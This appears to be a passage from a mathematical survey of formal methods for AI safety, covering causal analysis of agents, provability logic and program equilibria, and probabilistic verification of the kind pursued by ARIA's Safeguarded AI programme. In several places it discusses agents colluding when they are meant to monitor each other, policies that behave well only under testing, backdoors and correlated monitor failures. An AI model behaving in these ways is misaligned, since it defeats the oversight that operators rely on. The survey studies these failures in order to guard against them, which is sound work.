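*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, was an early attempt to put such questions to trained agents. The researchers trained small reinforcement-learning agents on two-dimensional grids and studied them as black boxes. A simulator treated agent and environment as deterministic functions of a random seed and let an analyst rewind a run, change one thing and continue. For each of six questions, the analyst wrote down a simple causal model and estimated its unknown probabilities, usually from 1,000 simulated runs.

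One experiment showed why watching an agent is not enough. Two agents had to collect a reward at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. The first had trained only in mazes where sand on the floor went with a reward on the left and grass with a reward on the right, while the second had trained on all four combinations. In mazes like the first agent's training mazes, both went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the analyst moved the reward to the left independently of the floor, the second agent's probability of going left stayed at 0.996, but the first's fell to 0.536 because it had learned to follow the floor. In a similar experiment, agents had to remember a cue while walking down a corridor. An agent without internal memory kept track of the cue by walking along one wall. After a push to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end with probability 0.107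 for one cue and 0.004 for the other, while an agent with memory still reached it with probability 0.996.

The counterfactual experiment used two gated rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. One gate opened at random. The analyst saw an unknown agent take the red reward and asked what it would have taken if the other gate had opened. Déletang and colleagues assumed they could not rewind this run, as with an agent in the real world or a company's proprietary system. They therefore trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, estimated how each behaved, and gave the two types equal prior probability. After seeing the unknown agent take red, the analyst assigned a probability of 0.996 to it preferring red and 0.992 to it also taking red if the other gate had opened.

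The second figure equals 0.996² + 0.004² because the analyst draws the agent's random choices afresh behind the other gate. If the analyst instead held those choices fixed, and they didn't depend on the gate, the answer would be 1. The choice of method makes a negligible difference here, but it would be decisive for the steady and switching policies.

A larger assumption is that these two types are the only ones. An agent that takes red behind one gate and green behind the other would have produced the same observation. If the analyst had given this third type the same prior probability as the other two, the answer would have fallen from 0.992 to about one half. Only the prior ruled out this type, which is the kind of agent a safety evaluation most needs to detect. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about a single agent without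 a suitable population of reference agents. They also doubt that the method scales easily, because people have to think of the right hypotheses and experiments.

### Who decides which worlds are close?

Both accounts depend on the designer to supply something, a similarity relation in one and a set of mechanisms in the other. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that ordinary similarity gives the wrong answers. In the log example, a world with no approval but with an intruder who forges the entry differs from the actual world in two facts. A world in which the log stays empty and the agent waits differs in three. Counting differences makes the intruder's world closer, which wrongly implies that the agent would have deleted anyway. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. Avoiding large violations of natural law comes first, then matching the actual world exactly for as much of history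 as possible, then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. This ranking gives the right result for the log, because in the closest world history stays the same until just before the approval and then follows the usual laws. Critics find the ranking suspicious because Lewis chose it to match judgments people had already made.

Lai and Pustejovsky adopt Pearl's more principled answer that worlds with different causal laws are further away than worlds with the same laws. They show how to build this into a logic by turning a causal model into a game of the kind ATL uses. Each variable becomes a player, and its equation becomes that player's strategy. If a vase breaks exactly when the cat pushes it, the player for "broken" always copies the player for "pushed". An intervention gives one player additional moves and leaves the other strategies in place.

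Causal models move the dispute from the similarity relation to the causal graph. Two graphs with arrows in opposite directions can fit the same observations but imply different effects of an intervention. Experiments can test part of this. Déletang and colleagues put a red agent and a blue agent in a corridor, where one led and the other imitated it, both moving at the same moment. From observation alone, the probability that blue was the leader stayed at 0.5. It rose to 0.823 when the analyst forced red to go left and blue went right. But by the hierarchy theorem, experiments of this kind can't settle the counterfactual layer, so counterfactual claims still depend on some assumptions about mechanisms.

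Causal models also restrict what a designer can say. As Lai and Pustejovsky point out, the antecedent in Pearl's framework has to be a list of variables with their values. "If Ann or Ben had asked" does not have this form, and neither does "if the agent had eventually stopped logging for good". Extensions exist for "or", while Finkbeiner and Siber's logics accept any antecedent that their temporal language can express. (Counterfactuals about what a fixed program outputs are a separate difficulty, because their antecedents are mathematically impossible.)

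When several parties act, the designer also has to choose what to hold fixed about the others. Suppose we want to know whether the operators would have stopped the agent if it had deleted a record without approval. If closeness preserves their actual moves, they would have done nothing, because they had no reason to act in the actual run. If it preserves their strategies, they would have sent a request. For safety claims about oversight, preserving strategies is usually better, because otherwise every safeguard that responds to the agent counts as absent. In *Where Responsibility Takes You*, Canavotto (2020) observes that Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts leave out time and agency, and that later versions added branching time but not agents. She therefore adds counterfactuals to STIT logic, which includes choices in its models.

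Some logicians define counterfactual conditionals without possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, define them through proofs, in a system built for moral reasoning by machines. They also review an older family of theories, in which "if A were true, C would be true" holds if A and suitable background laws together imply C. The standard objection to these theories is that they are circular, since the suitable laws are those that would still have held if A had been true. Somebody still has to choose which statements to keep, much as possible-worlds theories require a choice of which worlds are close.

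Finkbeiner and Siber hold that no definition of explainability is universally correct, and they let each agent have its own relation. In their hiring example, they consider a relation for the applicant that excludes runs in which her gender changes, because an explanation that she can't act on may be useless to her. The system that reveals the recruiter's choice then fails the requirement for the applicant, even though neither the system nor anyone's observations have changed. The corresponding requirement still holds for the recruiter. A company could exploit this freedom by choosing a relation under which its product passes, but the relation is an explicit formula, so a regulator can read it and reject it.

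A regulator could also demand that the conditional hold under every closeness relation that anyone might reasonably propose. If A is false in the actual world and there is no limit on these relations, the demand requires C to hold in every accessible world where A holds. If C failed in one of those worlds, some relation would rank that world closer than every other A-world, and the conditional would be false under that relation. A regulator who wants a weaker guarantee has to specify which relations to exclude, for instance those that rank worlds as closest when they preserve the operators' exact messages but alter the agent's own code.

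## Provability logic and agents that read each other's programs

An agent may interact with another program that can read the agent's source code. That program can respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so a guarantee for the agent has to hold against every program it could face. Provability logic can express such guarantees when each program bases its action on what it can prove about the other.

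The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two companies' records agents each hold a backup of the other company's records. An agent that deletes the backup it holds saves its own company 1 unit in storage and costs the other company 2.

| Payoff to this agent's company | Other agent keeps | Other agent deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | 0 |
| Delete | 3 | 1 |

Each agent gets 1 more by deleting the backups, whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts that both will delete them and get 1, although they would each get 2 if both kept them. Keeping the backups counts as cooperating, and deleting them counts as defecting.

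Other outcomes become possible if the agents read each other's code before they act. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither company can gain by switching to a different program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs.

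### Löb's theorem

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs have numerical codes, so PA can express "program X cooperates with program Y", written [X(Y)] here. It can also express "PA proves φ", written □φ. (This box has nothing to do with the one in Lewis's □→.) Gödel–Löb logic (GL) is the logic of this box. Its formulas are

φ ::= p | ⊥ | φ → φ | □φ

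where ⊥ is a contradiction, and ¬φ abbreviates φ → ⊥. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies and

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

GL's rules let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and □φ from φ. Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when we replace its letters with arithmetical sentences. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that a formula is a theorem of GL if every such replacement gives a theorem of PA.

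The last axiom expresses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The formula □φ → φ states only that φ is true if PA proves it, but PA cannot prove the formula unless it also proves φ.

For the proof, suppose PA proves □φ → φ. A standard construction of self-referring sentences gives a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

1. From ψ → (□ψ → φ), PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
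2. PA also proves □ψ → □□ψ, because a proof of ψ is something PA can check. So PA proves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. By the choice of ψ, that formula is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, PA proves φ.

If φ is ⊥, then □φ → φ states that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

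### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

[FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to end up defecting. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none got it right at first. Let a be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and b be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

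1. By definition, PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.
2. A proof of a ∧ b contains a proof of each half, so PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
3. Combining these, PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates. This step doesn't require the proof system to be sound (to prove only true statements), although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes that it is. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists, whether or not the proof's conclusion is true. The argument also never uses the programs' text, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages.

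The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two of these programs both defect, by the same reasoning with cooperation and defection swapped.

The guarantee that no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates requires PA to be sound. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves [X(FB)]. If PA is sound, [X(FB)] is true, so X cooperates too. This holds for every program X.

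PA cannot prove the guarantee that no agent exploits FairBot. For a given agent X, the guarantee is □[X(FB)] → [X(FB)], so by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. For DefectBot, which always defects, the guarantee amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, which states that PA is consistent. People who rely on FairBot therefore need grounds outside PA for trusting PA.

### PrudentBot

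FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would pay 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, and argue that nobody owes the virus a favour in return. Their PrudentBot adds a condition, that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

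[PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])

PrudentBot searches for a proof of the added condition in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". (PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.) The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof in PA.

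PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. The proof that nobody exploits it is the same as FairBot's.

A program must test its opponent against a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a program's formula refers only to how the opponent treats that program, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. The formula therefore has the same truth value for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so the program cooperates with CooperateBot too.

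### Computing the outcome of a match

The outcome of a match between modal agents is computable, even though no algorithm can decide, for every arithmetical sentence, whether PA proves it. A modal agent's action is given by a formula about how the opponent treats it and certain simpler modal agents, and every statement about that treatment must be inside a box, the symbol for provability. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently even when they always behave alike.

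We can calculate what these agents do using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The worlds are steps in the calculation, not deployments. At every world, ⊥ is false, the connectives work as usual, and □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world below n. Every boxed formula is therefore true at world 0, since no worlds are below it. All statements about the opponent are inside boxes, and the values of these boxed statements at a world depend only on lower worlds, so circular definitions can still be evaluated.

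Take PrudentBot against FairBot. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", f "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot" and q "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". Then

- p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q)
- f ↔ □p
- q ↔ □⊥

The last row of the table is PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot, whose formula simplifies to □□⊥.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | true | false | false | false |
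| f | true | true | true | true |
| p | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

At world 1, f is true because p is true at world 0. The truth of p at world 1 requires both f and ¬□⊥ → ¬q to be true at world 0. The implication is true there because □⊥ is true there. The same reasoning works at every later world, so the two programs cooperate. If PrudentBot searched for the DefectBot proof in PA instead of PA+1, p would require □¬q, which is false from world 1 on because q is true at world 0. Both programs would then defect.

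The calculation always ends. Once a boxed formula is false at some world, it stays false at every higher one, so its value changes at most once. If no boxed formula changes value between two neighbouring worlds, none changes later. With N different boxed formulas, all values are therefore constant from world N onward, if not earlier.

The final values are the actual outcomes. GL's fixed-point theorem shows that each sentence in the match is equivalent to a formula without letters, and GL proves every such formula that is true at all worlds. So if a sentence is true from world N on, GL proves that it follows from ¬□…□⊥ with N boxes. That formula is one of the consistency statements above, and it is true if PA is sound. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot starts at world 2, so PA+2 proves it. Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a computer program that two of them wrote.

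### Proofs about actions not taken

An agent with several actions needs a more general rule than FairBot's. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has a program choose the output that logically implies the best outcome. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, turns this into a modal rule:

1. For every action a and outcome o, check whether PA proves a → o.
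2. Take the action whose proved outcome is best, breaking ties by a fixed order. If there is no such proof, take a default action.

All the checks are boxed formulas, so the agent's action is again a fixed point. In a comment on the post, Benya Fallenstein suggests a general framework in which the agent's formulas must put everything inside boxes. The environment's formulas don't have this restriction, because an environment can run the agent, while the agent can only reason about the environment.

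The problem is that a → o is true whenever a is false. For a fixed program, a is false for every action the program doesn't take, so if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to every possible outcome. Lewis's closest worlds don't help, because the same program gives the same output on the same input in every world.

Such spurious proofs can make an agent choose the worse option. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and let s mean that it takes the $5. The agent takes the $5 if it can prove "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. The part about $5 is trivially true. Since taking the $10 brings $10, the part about $10 is true only if the agent doesn't take it, so that part is equivalent to s. The agent's rule is then s ↔ □s, and by Löb's theorem PA proves s. The agent therefore takes the $5, because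 it has a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

A published example went wrong in a similar way. In a 2022 paper, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its proof search is long enough. If the program found a proof of the conditional, it would defect, and the conditional is true whenever the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

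cousin_it's rule avoids the damage by comparing all the proved outcomes. Suppose that PA is sound and that, for each action, it proves which outcome the environment's code assigns to it. The agent takes the action with the best proved outcome, and by soundness that outcome occurs. It is at least as good as what any other action would have brought. Spurious proofs can still exist, as Fallenstein pointed out, but only harmless ones. Earlier versions used a "chicken rule", by which an agent that proves it will not take some action takes it immediately. In a sound system, no such proof can then exist.

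The condition that PA proves each action's outcome is hard to meet. Let a now mean that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves a, written □a. The statement "If I defect, FairBot defects" is then ¬a → ¬□a, which is equivalent to □a → a. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves a, in which case the proof of the statement is spurious.

### Trusting a successor

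The records agent might also write a new version of itself, and its designer would want the approval rule to survive the change. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent which acts only on proofs has difficulty approving such a successor. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent takes an action only if it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe.
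2. Starting a successor is an action, so the agent must first prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
3. The successor follows the same rule with a theory T′. The agent can't predict the successor's actions one by one. It knows only that the successor will do b only if T′ proves "b is safe".
4. To conclude that b is safe, the agent needs T to prove, for every b, "if T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
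5. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The simplest way around this problem is for an agent to approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Suppose "safe" means that no unapproved deletion ever happens, so a single unapproved deletion would refute a claim of safety. If a theory is consistent, any claim of this form that it proves is true. An agent that reasons in PA+3 can therefore approve a successor in PA+2, which can approve one in PA+1, which can approve one in PA. Each successor's theory is weaker than the last, and at PA no consistency assumptions are left.

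The agent could also settle for proving that its successor acts only on proofs. This is easy, and people who already believe that T is sound may find it reassuring. But it changes the criterion in step 2, because the agent has not proved that the successor's actions are safe.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, so the descent to weaker theories need not end. Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, puts an unspecified number κ into the theory. The agent may infer a claim about κ − 1 from a successor's proof of the same claim about κ, which lets all generations share one theory. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes the limits of both proposals. The infinite sequence lets an agent trust its successor's proofs only for claims that a single counterexample could refute, and basic parametric polymorphism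 requires the designer to split the safety condition into claims about individual time steps. A stronger version of parametric polymorphism can handle some goals of the form "do this eventually".

Liveness goals, which require that something eventually happens, are difficult because of the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that it or a successor eventually presses a button. If each agent can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, each can leave the job to the next, and nobody ever presses it. Full trust in successors is therefore dangerous for liveness goals, even where logic permits it.

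Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation, but he gave no positive result. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for work on this programme, asks whether the obstacle matters if the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes more capable. Fixing the top level might make useful properties easier to prove, but it excludes agents that redesign themselves completely.

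### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined above, cannot be run because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs. A runnable version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of at most k symbols and cooperates if it finds one that its opponent cooperates. The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols".

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this setting. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves

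□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k,

then it also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. For FairBotₖ against itself, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) is k. The theorem works because one general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k, roughly log k. For large k, this fits easily within the limit. The result extends to different programs with different limits, provided that each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

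Critch's theorem requires that the system can verify its own proofs without making them much longer, and he argued that linear growth was a reasonable expectation. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for a specific extension of PA. This suffices because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k. They verified their results in the proof assistant Lean, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks every proof, so a reader has to trust only Lean, the logic library they used and ten definitions. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so nobody knows how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate.

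They also settled how FairBot and its mirror image act against each other, a question that had been open since 2022. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns every proof in their system into another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot can't be exploited, so it can't be the one that cooperates. It therefore defects and its mirror image cooperates, at every limit k.

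PrudentBot is harder because it needs a proof that its opponent's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, so the proof system would have proved something false. In a sound system, the program therefore finds no such proof and defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

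With the same limit for all searches, Duclaux and colleagues therefore could not determine whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself or with FairBot. Two PrudentBots cooperate if short enough proofs of failure exist, and otherwise both defect. Cooperation in either pairing would require the system to prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols, and whether it can is an open problem. Of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs, 69 have a proved outcome and nine depend on questions of this kind.

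Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems carry over to bounded programs "with the right parameters". One could give PrudentBot's DefectBot check a much higher proof-length limit than the searches it has to reason about. A proof could then list every candidate within the lower limit and show that none works, but the length of that list grows exponentially with that limit.

### What the other program can see

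The results also assume that each program can read the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Their version of FairBot cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a total probability of at least α. It loses FairBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector, because the distribution can be misleading.

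Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs and measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. When this information reflected how programs behave, a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 for α = 0.5, at 0.48 for α = 0.8, and only at full transparency for α = 1. These figures assume that the open proof-length questions have negative answers. If the answers are positive, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. They point out that when AI agents are supposed to monitor each other, this cooperation would be collusion, so more transparency between agents could weaken oversight.

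Even with exact code, the method for computing outcomes works only for modal agents, although FairBot's guarantee holds against every program. No modal agent is best in any simple sense, because if two of them ever behave differently against the same modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues present their theorems as showing what is possible, not what is practical. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can search for proofs about it in this way.

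In practice, one system usually learns about another by testing it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, program equilibria produce only the outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Black-box testing allows such changes on every untested input, which is how policy B can delete without approval only in the live system.

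## Probabilistic specifications and world models

Proofs about source code can give absolute guarantees, but a deployed agent also depends on networks, disks and people, which can fail. Even a policy that always waits for approval will delete a record too early if a faulty log shows an approval that nobody gave. A language model that samples its outputs usually gives every possible action a nonzero probability, so nobody can guarantee that the model, on its own, will never delete without approval. A designer may still be able to guarantee that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

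### A temporal logic with probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the logic of Makarova and Abbas's constraints, can state such limits. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published it in 1994. Its models are Markov chains. A Markov chain has states, and each state has a probability distribution over the next state that doesn't depend on anything earlier. PCTL has formulas φ about states and formulas ψ about runs:

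φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈q(ψ)
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

Here ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, and q is a number between 0 and 1. P≤q(ψ) means that the probability of ψ is at most q, and P≥q(ψ) means that it is at least q. U≤k requires its right side to become true within k steps, and F≤k φ abbreviates true U≤k φ.

An example is a records agent with four states. In w it waits for approval to delete a record, in g the operators have approved the deletion, and in d the agent has deleted the record with that approval. In x it has misread the log and deleted the record without approval. The atom bad is true only at x.

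| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w | w | 0.9 |
| w | g | 0.098 |
| w | x | 0.002 |
| g | d | 1 |
| d | d | 1 |
| x | x | 1 |

To evaluate P≤0.01(F bad) at w, let v be the probability of ever reaching x from w. After one step the agent is back in w with probability 0.9 and in x with probability 0.002, and from g it can no longer reach x. So v = 0.9v + 0.002, which gives v = 0.02. This exceeds 0.01, so the formula is false. The chance of a misreading is 0.002 per step, but the agent waits ten steps on average. The probability of reaching x within k steps is 0.02 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), or 0.0094 for six steps and 0.0104 for seven. P≤0.01(F≤6 bad) is therefore true, and a designer could meet the limit by ending each session after six steps.

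Formulas can contain other probability bounds. This one concerns shutdown:

P≤0(F(stop ∧ P<0.99(F≤10 halt)))

It means that, with probability 1, whenever the operators request a stop, the chance of a halt within ten steps is at least 0.99.

Holding with probability 1 is slightly weaker than holding on every run. An agent that tosses a coin at each step and halts on heads will halt with probability 1, even though in one possible run the coin lands tails forever. P≥1(F halt) is therefore true of this agent, while the CTL formula AF halt is false.

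PCTL compares each probability with a fixed number, so it can't express the requirement that a randomised policy be equally likely to delete in the test copy and the live system. HyperPCTL, which Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, adds quantifiers over starting states and can compare two probabilities with each other.

### One distribution or a set of them

The result v = 0.02 depends on the designer's estimates of how often operators approve and how often the agent misreads the log. If, at each step, operators approve with probability r and the agent misreads the log with probability e, the same calculation gives v = e/(r + e). Suppose the designer knows only that r is between 0.045 and 0.099, and e between 0.001 and 0.005.

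| | Approval r | Misreading e | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Estimate | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Worst case | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The formula P≤0.05(F bad) is true for the estimate but false for the set, because a bound over a set has to hold for its worst member. The tightest bound that holds for the whole set is 0.10.

A Bayesian would instead give each possibility a weight and take the weighted average. With equal weights on the best and worst cases, the probability of a violation is 0.055. That is reasonable for one session, but misleading for 1,000 sessions that share the same unknown rates, because the expected number of sessions with a violation is 55, while the actual number would be about 10 or about 100.

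A set can also cover unknown dependence between parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If two monitors each missed 1% of unapproved deletions independently, only 0.01% would get past both. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the set has to include the case in which they miss the same deletions, and the bound rises back to 1%. This case is quite plausible when both monitors use the same language model.

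The designer must also specify whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed during a run. Suppose harm occurs exactly when a server is down at step 1 and up at step 2. At each step the server is down with probability p, independently of the other step, and p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is the same at both steps, the probability of harm is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p can change between steps, the worst case is p = 0.8 at step 1 and p = 0.2 at step 2, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the records agent, the worst case is 0.10 either way.

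### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general approach to AI safety, called guaranteed safe AI, that centres on guarantees of this kind. They begin with the weaknesses of testing. People who deliberately look for failures can still miss serious ones, and a developer may have hidden a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release despite months of evaluation.

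Test results also support weaker bounds than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would pass such a test 37% of the time (e⁻¹). With 95% confidence, the tester can claim only that the rate is below three per million miles. Even this bound holds only if conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Testing also cannot easily rule out a system that recognises the test and behaves well only during it, which is how policy B passes.

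Their alternative has three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system affects the world. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable. It can cover any important requirement, including ones that are not safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.
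- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The evidence may be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases.

If 𝓜 is the set of Markov chains above, a certificate for the records agent would assert

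M, w ⊨ P≤0.1(F bad) for every M in 𝓜.

To apply this to the live system, someone still has to show that the system behaves like one of the chains in 𝓜.

The certificate can be short. One type, a supermartingale certificate, assigns a number V ≥ 0 to each state, with V = 1 at x, such that the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next. The expected value of V after any number of steps from w is therefore at most V(w). This expected value is also at least the probability of having reached x by then, because V is 1 at x and the agent never leaves x. The probability of ever reaching x is therefore at most V(w).

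For the records agent, take V(w) = 0.1, V(x) = 1 and V(g) = V(d) = 0. The only condition that needs any calculation is the one at w:

0.1 × (1 − r − e) + e ≤ 0.1

This simplifies to 9e ≤ r, which holds for the whole set because 9 × 0.005 = 0.045. Finding suitable numbers for a large system can take a long search, but checking them only requires testing one such condition per state.

### What ARIA asked a specification language to do

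The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, built a £59 million programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's April 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, listed the desired features of a language, or family of languages, for world models, specifications and certificates. Correctness would mean that, for every model in a class, the probability of harmful outcomes stays below a limit set by society.

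| Wish in the call | What it would mean for the records agent |
|---|---|
| World models of many kinds, including differential equations, Petri nets, Markov chains, causal models and language models | One description covers the server's disks, the operators and the agent |
| Probability, nondeterminism and undefined outcomes in the same model | Disk faults have known rates, while the operators' choices have none |
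| Several ways to combine models | Separate teams describe the log and the agent, then connect them |
| Exact and approximate relations between models | A four-state chain can stand in for the real software |
| Several formats for certificates | The checker accepts V or a proof from an automatic solver |
| Version control | A change to the log requires new proofs only where they depend on it |

In the call, ARIA also wanted the language to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. A verifier that had to analyse the agent itself would face a much larger network, because 100 million parameters is small for a language model. ARIA thought the most promising approach was to verify a backup controller that can take over from an untrusted AI system before anything goes wrong. For the records agent, a monitor would compare each proposed deletion with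 the log. If the monitor found no approval, the backup would refuse the deletion and wait. The guarantee would then depend on the monitor, the backup and the log, but not on the language model's weights.

ARIA didn't choose a particular temporal logic. The call asked for certificates for statements built from linear inequalities between the probabilities of facts at different times, and added that the language "may support a richer probabilistic temporal logic". An example of such an inequality is

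P(halted at step 12) ≥ P(stop requested at step 2) − 0.01.

An agent could satisfy this by halting in the wrong runs. If the operators request a stop in half of all runs, an agent that halts only in the other half makes both probabilities 0.5. The designer can prevent this by having each state record whether a request has occurred. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) presents a theory in which a trajectory includes the joint distribution of states at different times, which also excludes such an agent.

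Most of the projects ARIA funded were about foundations. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map to and combine with one another. Others concern Petri nets, communication protocols, logics for machine learning and the semantics of probabilistic programs. Only one has temporal logic in its title, and it is about supermartingale certificates.

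### How the programme changed

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to use the new language, but Dalrymple stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he said that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon appear without its help. ARIA would instead extend the mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

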